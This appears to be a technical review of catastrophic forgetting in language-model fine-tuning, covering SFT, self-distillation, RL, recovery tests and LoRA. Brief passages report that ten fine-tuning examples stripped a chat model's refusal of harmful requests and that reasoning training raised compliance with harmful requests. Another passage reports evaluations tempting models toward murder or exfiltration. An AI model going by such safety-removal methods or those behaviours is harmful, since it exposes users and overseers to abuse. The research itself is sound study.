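| Task | Method | Gain | Loss | Gain if loss ≤ 2 | Gain if loss ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
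| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar examination | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar examination | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

Well-tuned SFT is about as good as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use, but clearly worse on the bar exam. Training on the bar exam lowered general capability by 9.9 points with SFT and 5.4 with self-distillation. When the loss was limited to three points, self-distillation gained more than twice as much on the exam as SFT. Most of self-distillation's advantage in retaining general capability was in mathematics and programming. MATH scores fell by 19 points with SFT and 2 with self-distillation, while IFEval scores fell by about 23 with either method.

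The tool-use figures may be slightly too favourable to both methods, because Joshi and colleagues chose the settings using the same 97 questions that they used for the final score. For the other tasks, they used separate questions for choosing settings and for scoring. Many of the bar exam test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gain on that task is partly recall.

Other settings mattered less. At learning rates below the point where severe losses began, models learned the new task at least as well with small batches as with large ones, probably because small batches allow more steps in the same two epochs, and they forgot no more. A third epoch at a low rate improved learning slightly, but less than raising the rate did. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' results, because their low-rate runs lasted many more epochs.

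The same pattern held for Qwen2.5-14B. With the joint rule, SFT on chemistry gained 26.5 points and lost 1.3. On the bar exam, SFT gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3, while self-distillation gained 24.6 and lost 3.0.

Trying every combination takes a lot of computing time. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the whole study took about 3,000 GPU hours. They suggest a shorter search that starts with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate. If the average loss exceeds two points, the developer tries lower rates, and otherwise higher ones, halving the range each time. A last run checks whether a larger batch helps. Applied to the existing results, this search needed four runs instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best joint score for the bar exam.

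### What remains of the on-policy explanation

Joshi and colleagues conclude that ordinary SFT can also learn without forgetting, so on-policy training is not what makes this possible. They support this by rerunning four cases from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell in the table gives the change on the trained task, followed by the average change on the other tasks. "Harsh" SFT uses settings close to the original study's, and "gentle" SFT uses lower learning rates and smaller batches.

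| Model and trained task | Harsh SFT | Gentle SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the loss from SFT in these cases came from its settings, but RL still had a smaller advantage. With the 1-billion-parameter model, GRPO lost almost nothing, while even gentle SFT lost about three or four points. On MMLU, GRPO also learned more. Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT here but reported only one GRPO configuration per case, so tuning GRPO as well might widen the gap. They also left out Countdown because its published training answers contain no reasoning, although SFT had caused some of its worst losses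 there.

Self-distillation, an on-policy method, also worked over a wider range of learning rates than SFT and usually failed less badly when it did fail. But it could still lose several points of retention for almost no extra learning when Joshi and colleagues selected settings on the new task alone. On-policy training is still the safer choice for a developer who runs one configuration and never measures retention.

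The finding is also consistent with the distance explanation in *RL's Razor*, because a low learning rate may preserve old abilities by keeping the model's answers close to the original ones. *RL's Razor* tried dozens of settings for SFT and still found a worse trade-off than with RL. Its model was smaller, and its losses were largest in mathematics, which Joshi and colleagues did not use as a training task. It is hard to maintain that off-policy training must cause severe forgetting, but the weaker claim that it makes forgetting more likely, or harder to avoid on some tasks, is still tenable.

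### No warning from the training run

Joshi and colleagues found that neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved differed noticeably between runs that caused severe forgetting and runs that did not. They measured this distance in absolute and relative terms, using the sum of the changes, the root of the sum of their squares, and the largest single change. Tracking these measures during training would therefore not have replaced testing the model for lost abilities.

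The two-weight example suggests why distance is a poor guide to capability loss, since one change did four times as much damage as another of the same length. The two tool-use runs also suggest that distance is a poor guide. The harsh run used five times the learning rate but took only about 126 steps instead of 506. With the AdamW optimiser that Joshi and colleagues used, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The farthest a weight could travel was therefore only about 25 per cent greater in the harsh run, yet the loss of old abilities was more than seven times as large. This supports Rofin and colleagues' view that step size matters separately from total distance.

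The training loss is uninformative about capability loss because it is computed without any examples of the old tasks. Joshi and colleagues do not list KL divergence from the original model, the best predictor in *RL's Razor*, among their signals. KL divergence did poorly in *Retaining by Doing* when the method was always SFT. Testing it on Joshi and colleagues' 21 combinations would show whether it can separate safe SFT runs from harmful ones.

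### Losses that recover with more training

Fine-tuning on long reasoning data can cause a capability loss that shrinks as training continues. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from Qwen3-32B, using a learning rate of 0.00005 for eight epochs (640 steps). Scores on programming, science and instruction following, which were not in the training data, first fell, then recovered and ended above the starting point. GPQA rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9.

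Response length moved in the opposite direction, rising sharply early in training and then falling. Ren and colleagues found that models in the early phase wrote long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. They interpret this as the model copying the look of long reasoning before it learns to reason well. Part of the dip in performance may also come from responses that reached the length limit without an answer.

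Repeating the data helped more than adding new examples. In two 640-step runs with the same batch size, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9 per cent on GPQA, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8. Ren and colleagues saw clear signs of overtraining mainly when they combined a high learning rate, no learning-rate decay and 16 epochs. After a single epoch, a lower learning rate weakened transfer to other subjects. The low rate and short run that protected old abilities in Joshi and colleagues' experiments could therefore leave a model in the dip on this kind of data.

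Recovery depended on the data and the model. When trained on human-written solutions of mixed quality without long reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model recovered little or not at all, ending at 52.8 per cent on IFEval, 11 points below its starting score. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, even after eight epochs. Safety did not recover either. After training on long reasoning, the larger models were more likely to answer harmful requests, often after generating reasoning that justified doing so.

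These results apply only in part to finished chat models. Ren and colleagues chose to start from pretrained models, which have had no instruction tuning to lose. Their gains on IFEval may reflect a model learning to answer questions for the first time, whereas a chat model could only recover or improve a skill it already had. The closest evidence they cite on instruction-tuned models is *Through the Valley* (2025), which found that training on a small amount of long reasoning data lengthened answers and lowered mathematics scores, and that more data reversed this, especially in larger models. But that study varied the amount of data rather than the length of training, and it focused on mathematics, the skill being trained. A chat model's other abilities might also decline and then recover, which a researcher could check by testing them at several points during a long training run.

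## Is the ability destroyed or only harder to reach?

Ren and colleagues found that losses in science and instruction following reversed while fine-tuning was still running, which suggests that an ability can survive a fall in its score. Attempts to recover an ability should have different results depending on whether fine-tuning has destroyed it or only suppressed it, making it harder to reach.

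| Test | Suppressed ability | Destroyed ability | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different prompt, or the first words of a good answer | Returns | Stays low | The added words may give away part of the solution |
| Many attempts at each problem | Some attempts succeed | Nearly all fail | Lucky guesses |
| A short training run on unrelated material | Returns | Stays low | The material may teach the ability after all |
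| Relearning the old task | Much faster than the first time | About as slow as the first time | Related skills also speed up learning |

A successful attempt to recover the ability is stronger evidence than a failed one, since a failure may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong prompt or training material. As a control, researchers can give the same prompt or material to a model that never had the ability. If that model improves just as much, the prompt or material is teaching the ability rather than restoring it.

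The test with many attempts relies on a simple formula. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then over k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose fine-tuning lowers p, the chance of success on one attempt, from 50 to 5 per cent. With 64 attempts, the model would still succeed at least once 96 per cent of the time. If p had fallen to 0.1 per cent, that figure would be only 6 per cent. However, a model that guesses, and is right 2 per cent of the time, would also reach 73 per cent with 64 attempts.

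### Earlier evidence for hidden abilities

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) proposes that a model implicitly infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the trained tasks. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 paper as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

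Two papers from 2024 used the term "pseudo forgetting". One of them, *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, gave models the first part of a correct worked explanation for tasks they seemed to have forgotten. Given the first 20 per cent of the words, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters partly recovered. The paper argues that an opening this short sets the direction of the answer without giving away the solution. Longer openings are weaker evidence that the ability survives, because the model may be using the part of the solution it was given.

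The other paper, *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), found that a loss can start as suppression and later become real. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama 2 models on general instructions for up to ten epochs, then tried to restore each version by briefly training it on ordinary web text, similar to its pretraining data. For versions from early in fine-tuning, this brought scores on two multiple-choice tests back to the original level or above. It no longer did so after about four epochs for the 7-billion-parameter model and two for the 13-billion-parameter one. The differences were small, since the smaller model's MMLU scores all lay between about 41 and 47 per cent. A longer restoring run might also have closed the remaining gap.

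Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent.

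To test whether the old facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent after those 150 steps, and to 96 per cent at the end of the second stage. This is strong evidence that the facts survived, because the model could not have inferred one invented person's birthday from another's. But the recovery run used a lot of data from the old task, so it does not show that unrelated material would have been enough.

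They also found that a chat model could recover a lost behaviour with very little training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it fully obedient lowered its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model then raised the rate to about 99 per cent. The lost behaviour was a habit of refusing, which may be easier to restore than a skill like mathematics.

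### Tests on chat models

The paper with the pirate experiment also reports several recovery tests on student models that had become worse at mathematics after training on Llama-3.1-8B's chat replies.

In the experiment with two labels, the fine-tuned model still solved the problems under the student's own label, so training had not erased the ability. However, half of the training data was the student's own replies, which may have preserved the ability. The damage can therefore be confined to one context, but it may not be when all the data comes from the teacher.

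The recovery runs test ordinary training more directly. The researchers took students trained only on the teacher's replies and briefly trained them on chat replies the students had written before the damage. A small number of these replies usually restored most of the lost performance. General chat contains little mathematics, so the replies are very unlikely to have taught the students to solve Olympiad problems from scratch. However, the replies came from the undamaged model, so training on them may move the weights back towards their original values in ways that affect more than style. Repeating the run with the same number of replies from a third model would help separate these effects.

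The researchers also started a damaged Qwen model's answers with text from the original Qwen model. These openings could contain useful steps of the solution, so the researchers also gave them to Llama models for comparison. The damaged Qwen model improved much faster than the Llama models, which makes it unlikely that the openings helped only by giving away the solution. However, a Qwen model might be better at using a hint written by Qwen.

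The researchers compared the original Qwen3-30B-A3B with its damaged version on Olympiad problems, counting a problem as solved if any of up to 64 attempts was correct. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, but it did not close. Some narrowing is inevitable when both models solve most problems, because neither can score above 100 per cent. The remaining gap could mean that some of the ability was gone, or that the damaged model could still solve the hardest problems but too rarely to succeed within 64 attempts.

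The researchers trained damaged students on Olympiad problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. This often recovered performance, but not reliably, and they suspect that better settings would have recovered more. Even a full recovery would be hard to interpret, because rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems can teach new ability as well as restore lost ability.

Most of these tests used LoRA, which might only strengthen or weaken what the model already does, whereas full fine-tuning might overwrite an ability. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests on the students with fewer than 100 billion weights, this time using full fine-tuning. The Qwen students again recovered all their performance after training on their own replies. Llama-3.3-70B recovered only partly, and had also done worse under both labels in the two-label experiment.

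The Llama result is the strongest evidence of lasting damage in these tests, but it comes from one model and one recovery method. The researchers suggest that the student may not have reliably distinguished its own replies from those of the smaller Llama model, but they could not explain why this would matter only in full fine-tuning.

### Fast changes in habit, slow loss of ability

A recovery test is more convincing if the researchers decide beforehand what result would count as recovery. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) set such a threshold for a model that had been trained in reasoning on repeated solutions and then lost much of that ability in further fine-tuning. The ability would count as suppressed if five training updates closed at least three-quarters of the gap between this model and one trained on each solution only once.

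The updates used correct solutions the base model had written for new problems. After instruction tuning, one update raised the damaged model's score from 59.3 to 84.7 per cent, and five closed 98 per cent of the gap. After a harsher stage of training on answers without reasoning, twenty updates closed 97 per cent of the gap. This is too little training to build a reasoning ability from scratch. However, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* points out that the reasoning is gone in practice for anyone who stops after the fine-tuning.

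How easily a suppressed ability can be recovered may depend on how long fine-tuning continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. They used the savings test in its original form, adding French back to the training data to see how quickly the model relearned it. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but recovered it immediately when they added French back at that stage. After about 100 steps, relearning became much slower, and the model's internal activity no longer distinguished coherent French from shuffled words.

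In small models trained on an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to updates that keep pushing in the same direction, and the slow change to random variation between training batches. Suppose each step moves a weight by the learning rate, 0.0001. If every step goes in the same direction, the weight moves by 0.01 in 100 steps. If the directions are random, the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so moving that far takes about 10,000 steps. Halving the learning rate doubles the steps needed to 200 when the direction is constant, but quadruples them to about 40,000 when it is random.

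The measured time until the model stopped using the removed grammar rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until its internal representation of them decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. A low learning rate should therefore leave a longer period in which the model's habit has changed but its ability is intact. The number of steps will differ in a large chat model. In tests on two small Qwen2.5-Coder models, the two timescales separated only in limited cases.

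Palit and colleagues also found a fast, reversible loss and a slow, lasting one, in their case of facts. They attribute the fast loss to a shift that affects all the old facts together, and the slow loss to changes in individual facts. Suppose a model answering an old question gives Paris, the correct answer, a score of 5, Rome a 3 and Boston a 1. Fine-tuning on new facts whose answers include Boston may raise Boston's score by 6 on every question. The model now answers Boston, but Paris still leads Rome by 2, so removing the common shift would restore the right answer. A change that raised Rome above Paris on this question alone would damage the fact itself.

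Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. The model's recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall of the old facts recovered as the model learned the new ones, then slowly declined again. The training data contained none of the old facts, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that had survived. When the training data instead paired real products with their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself. Training did not reverse the common shift in this case because the shift stayed useful, since the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer.

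### Repairs that use the original weights

Researchers can also try to repair a model by partly undoing the change in its weights. Palit and colleagues split the change in each weight matrix into independent directions and removed the largest one. This restored most of the old facts, even after training on real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) did nearly the opposite, keeping the largest directions and removing the many small ones, which they regard as noise from training. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven tasks and tested each resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. After medical training, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent. The repair reversed 88 per cent of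 that fall, bringing the score back to about 82. Across all 30 damaged scores, it reversed an average of 81 per cent of the loss, while the models kept 97 per cent of their accuracy on the trained tasks.

Such repairs put back part of the original model, which had the ability, so they cannot show that the ability survived in the fine-tuned model. Even a simple average of the original and fine-tuned weights reversed 76 per cent of the damage in Abro and Tahir's comparison. The repairs do show that much of the damage can be undone without undoing the new learning.

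The same limit applies to a study of factual knowledge that found a large loss from a small amount of additional data. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models for one epoch on short factual questions. They describe the models as pretrained rather than chat models. They sorted the questions by how often each model completed the fact correctly before this training.

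Scores peaked at 240 training examples. When Llama-3-8B trained on facts it had never completed correctly, its average accuracy was 8.86 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. The paper's headline figure of 14 per cent is larger because it compares 1,920 examples of these unknown facts with 240 examples of partly known ones. On facts the model had completed correctly more than three-quarters of the time before training, it scored 83 per cent after training on 1,920 unknown facts and 93 per cent after training on 1,920 facts it already knew well.

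Ye and colleagues then restored the weights that had changed most to their original values. For the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, restoring 20 per cent of the weights raised accuracy from 45.0 to 54.8 per cent, and restoring 40 per cent raised it to 55.4 per cent, about the level of the model trained on 240 such facts. Restoring 60 per cent reduced accuracy to below 2 per cent.

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90 per cent of the updates, measured by the total size of the changes rather than the number of weights, did not improve the model's knowledge. 20 per cent of the weights accounted for over 90 per cent of the total change. The study shows that a few hundred steps on unfamiliar facts can seriously disturb recall of familiar ones. It does not show whether the familiar facts were lost, because the researchers did not try to recover them without using the original weights.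 They tested factual questions like those in the training data, so the results provide little evidence about losses in reasoning or instruction following.

### Changes in the model's circuits

Another approach is to check whether the parts of a model that performed a task before fine-tuning still perform it afterward. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compares SFT and RL this way, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a set of chemistry questions. It examines attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The model has 576 heads, and the subset that matters for a task is called a circuit.

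To find a circuit, the researchers used pairs of questions with different answers, for example about two different molecules. They ran the model on the first question but replaced some heads' activity with their activity on the second:

mixed activity of head h = (1 − mₕ) × activity on question 1 + mₕ × activity on question 2

The number mₕ lies between 0 and 1. The search adjusts these numbers to make a chosen target answer likely while replacing as few heads as possible:

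search loss = −log p(target answer) + λ Σ mₕ

Here λ sets the penalty for each additional head. The heads that end with a high mₕ form the circuit.

The original model's circuit had 297 heads. After SFT, 52 per cent of them were still in the circuit, compared with 68 per cent after RL. The paper interprets this as SFT overwriting parts of the original circuit. But each circuit contains about half of all the heads, so a high overlap can arise by chance. A random set the size of the SFT circuit (about 265 heads) would include 46 per cent of the original heads, and one the size of the RL circuit (296 heads) would include 51 per cent. The overlap after SFT is therefore only slightly above chance. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely or the search gives unstable results. The paper does not report how well two searches on the same unchanged model agree.

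The circuit is also the one used for the new task, chemistry, not for the abilities the model might have lost. The paper states that SFT caused more forgetting but gives no benchmark scores for the old abilities, so it is unclear whether the models that lost more heads also lost more ability. A model can also keep an ability while using different heads for it.

The paper also gives some evidence that the change is reversible. It describes the RL model as a continuation of the SFT model. If the two circuits come from that sequence, RL brought back heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. A more direct test would trace the circuit for an old ability, such as arithmetic, before fine-tuning, after it, and after a short recovery run. If the original heads returned along with the score, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had only suppressed the ability.

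## Does training only a small part of the weights protect the model?

Partly restoring the original weights can undo much of a capability loss, so a developer might try to limit how far fine-tuning moves them. The most common way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which often reduces forgetting but does not reliably prevent it.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces a matrix W with:

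W + (α/r) × BA

The original weight matrix W has m rows and n columns and stays frozen. Training changes only two other matrices, B with m rows and r columns, and A with r rows and n columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W and is added to it. The developer chooses the rank r, usually between 8 and 64, and the number α, which scales the addition. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original when training begins.

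Full fine-tuning can change all m × n numbers in the matrix, while LoRA trains m × r + r × n. For a matrix of 4096 by 4096 and a rank of 16, this gives:

full fine-tuning: 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216

LoRA: 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072

LoRA trains 0.78 per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. This saves a lot of memory, because the usual training software stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter it trains.

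However, training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The product BA normally alters every entry of the weight matrix. Nothing limits the size of the numbers in A and B, and doubling all of them quadruples the change. The rank limits only how many independent directions the change can have, and a single direction can be enough to affect every prompt. At rank 1, A is one row that measures a single feature of the layer's input, and B is one column that the layer adds to its output in proportion to that feature. If the feature is present in almost all text, the layer adds a multiple of B to its output whether the user asks about chemistry or poetry.

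LoRA restricts the directions that d, the weight change in the curvature formula, can take, but it does not limit the length of d or exclude directions in which the old loss curves steeply.

### Forgetting less or learning less?

A model that barely changes during training will forget little, but it may not learn the new task well. Testing whether a training method protects old abilities therefore requires comparing models that do equally well on the new task.

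In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming exercises or 395,000 mathematics problems. They used full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks of 16, 64 and 256, trained for 1 to 16 epochs, and tuned the learning rate for each method. They measured new learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K. They measured old abilities by the average score on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the harder part of ARC.

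At a typical rank, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less. After four epochs of programming exercises, the rank-16 model scored 35.8 per cent on HumanEval and 65.2 per cent on the old abilities, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 47.0 and 51.2. At rank 256, LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning on the new task, so the two methods can be compared fairly. The table gives scores in per cent for some of these models.

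| Training data | Method | Epochs | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Programming | Full fine-tuning | 4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Programming | Full fine-tuning | 8 | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 256 | 2 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Mathematics | Full fine-tuning | 1 | 60.4 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics | Full fine-tuning | 2 | 64.1 | 59.9 |

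When LoRA and full fine-tuning had both reached about 50 per cent on HumanEval, the LoRA model scored 18.5 points higher on the old abilities. Part of this gap comes from the extra epochs that full fine-tuning needed to reach that score. Stopping full fine-tuning after four epochs would have lowered its HumanEval score by less than three points and narrowed the gap in old abilities to 12 points, which is still a large advantage for LoRA.

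In mathematics, the two methods were nearly even. When both scored about 60.5 per cent on GSM8K, LoRA scored 0.9 points higher on the old abilities. When both had fallen to 59.9 on the old abilities, full fine-tuning was 1.6 points ahead on GSM8K. Biderman and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning offers the slightly better trade-off in mathematics. They also compared the methods on a broad mix of 326,000 instructions and conversations. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had retained slightly more than LoRA at any rank. After four epochs, LoRA had retained slightly more at ranks 16 and 64, and after six it had retained more at every rank.

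These results apply only loosely to small-scale fine-tuning of chat models. The study used much larger data sets and started from a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. It tested old abilities only with multiple-choice questions, which tend to understate losses. It therefore provides no evidence on whether LoRA protects the abilities that suffer most in a chat model.

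### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of forgetting inside the weight matrices. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the layer's input along one direction v, scales it by σ, and outputs it along another direction u. The u directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the v directions.

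Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the existing parts. LoRA often introduced strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. A direction u in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if:

largest cosine similarity between u and any original direction < ε

Here ε is a threshold, and the researchers repeated their counts for a range of values. A direction can differ from all the originals even though those originals together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can have a similarity as low as 1/64 with every one of them.

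Most of the experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equal accuracy, but LoRA usually caused less forgetting, measured by the loss on a sample of the pretraining text. This is further evidence that learning less is not the only reason LoRA causes less forgetting.

However, the advantage depended on the learning rate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with LoRA at several rates on one task, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did. The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant relationship with accuracy on the trained task, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the forgetting. The comparison used a single full fine-tuning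 baseline. It shows that badly tuned LoRA can forget more than ordinary full fine-tuning, but it does not show that LoRA is worse when both methods use good settings. This matters in practice because Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at learning rates about ten times as high as those for full fine-tuning.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing them to 30 per cent of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the trained task by only 0.1 per cent. Weakening original parts of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting.

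Repeated fine-tuning reversed LoRA's usual advantage. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA addition into the weights before starting the next task, its performance on earlier tasks fell faster than a fully fine-tuned model's. Each task added more intruder dimensions, and models with the lowest LoRA ranks did worst. A developer who expects to fine-tune a model many times can avoid this build-up by keeping a separate LoRA addition for each task.

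### A chat model that lost as much with LoRA

The alignment experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy provides a more direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning for current chat models. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less self-interested. To measure the effect, they used scenarios that tempt the model into murder or exfiltration and averaged the rates of the two behaviors. The LoRA runs used rank 64 and a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. With both methods, they trained for one pass through the data.

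| Training | GPQA accuracy | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 |
| LoRA | 0.480 | 0.018–0.027 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.505 | 0.013 |
| LoRA, least likely 5% of tokens masked | 0.633 | 0.043 |
| Full fine-tuning, least likely 5% of tokens masked | 0.566 | 0.030 |

Both methods almost eliminated the misbehaviour, so they can be compared at nearly equal target performance. Both lowered GPQA scores by about 20 points, and the 2.5-point difference between them is smaller than the standard error of either score, so LoRA gave no visible protection here.

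A small change to the training loss helped more. For the runs in the last two rows, de la Fuente and Conmy excluded from the loss the 5 per cent of answer tokens to which the original model assigned the lowest probability. GPQA accuracy rose by 15 points with LoRA and by 6 with full fine-tuning, while the misbehaviour stayed rare. LoRA may have an advantage with this change, but the full fine-tuning results come from one run each.

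Other LoRA experiments, including those by Twist and colleagues and those in the pirate paper, produced large capability losses. LoRA may still make a loss easier to reverse, since the clearest failure to recover in the pirate paper came after full fine-tuning.

### Penalties for moving the weights

Instead of limiting how many numbers it trains, a developer can add a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights move away from their starting values:

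total loss = loss on the new data + (λ/2) × Σ cᵢdᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the change in weight i, cᵢ is how heavily that change is penalized, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. An L2 penalty uses the same cᵢ for every weight. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, sets cᵢ to an estimate of how sharply the old loss curves along weight i, so it penalizes changes to important weights more.

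The earlier example with two weights shows why this can help. The old loss has a curvature of 8 along the first weight and 2 along the second, and the new task needs changes a and b that add up to 2. An L2 penalty favours the shortest change, with a = b = 1, which raises the old loss by 5. A curvature-weighted penalty favours a = 0.4 and b = 1.6:

increase in old loss = ½ (8 × 0.4² + 2 × 1.6²) = 3.2

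The second solution does less damage even though it moves the weights further in total, 1.65 units instead of 1.41.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents LaLoRA, which applies a curvature-weighted penalty to changes in the numbers in A and B. Before training, LaLoRA runs a few examples of old tasks through the model and computes the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers, then squares it for each trained number. A large square means that a small change in that number strongly affects those answers, so LaLoRA penalizes changes to it more heavily during fine-tuning. In the main experiment, one batch from each of three data sets was enough to estimate the squares.

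Sliwa and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16, with three random seeds. For each penalty, they report results at two strengths, one that favours learning and one that favours retention. They again measure old abilities by the average score, in per cent, on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC.

| Method | Old abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
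| L2 penalty, favouring learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| L2 penalty, favouring retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, favouring learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| LaLoRA, favouring retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |

LaLoRA retained up to 4.0 points more than ordinary LoRA and scored 0.8 points lower on GSM8K, a difference well within the variation between seeds. A strong L2 penalty could retain even more, but it lost 6.4 of the 24.8 points on GSM8K, so that model forgot less largely because it learned less. A weaker L2 penalty retained 2.4 points more than ordinary LoRA, almost the same as LaLoRA at its own weaker setting, and did not reduce learning. LaLoRA's curvature estimate therefore helped mainly when the researchers sought more retention, and its additional benefit was modest.

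LaLoRA also had an advantage in this test, because it used the same three data sets to estimate which weight changes would harm the old abilities and to measure those abilities afterward. When Sliwa and colleagues used only WinoGrande or only ARC for the estimate, forgetting still fell on all three, so the protection extends beyond the data set used. But the tests again covered only multiple-choice questions and a pretrained model. For a chat model, the developer would probably need to include examples of instruction following and free-form reasoning in the estimate.

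Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their original values, so it is not a substitute for these penalties. In the programming experiments of Biderman and colleagues, full fine-tuning caused roughly as much forgetting with weight decay as without it.

### Training outside the important directions

A stricter approach forbids some changes altogether. In the example with two weights, freezing the first weight and changing the second by 2 would raise the old loss by 4. This is better than the L2 solution but worse than the weighted one, because the second weight has to make the whole change.

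Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, apply this idea to directions rather than single weights. In the conference version of *Sculpting Subspaces*, published in 2026, they call the method Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning. It decomposes each weight matrix into its singular parts and protects the strongest ones, on the assumption that these hold the most important knowledge. Layers whose output closely resembles their input get more protection. At each training step, the method changes the gradient G to:

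G − UUᵀGVVᵀ

U contains the protected output directions and V the protected input directions. The subtraction removes the part of the gradient that would change how protected inputs produce protected outputs. Training can still change everything else in the matrix, including how it turns protected inputs into unprotected outputs. If U and V each cover half of the directions, the formula blocks only a quarter of the possible changes. The method therefore restricts training much less than LoRA at a typical rank, but it also protects less completely than the word "orthogonal" suggests.

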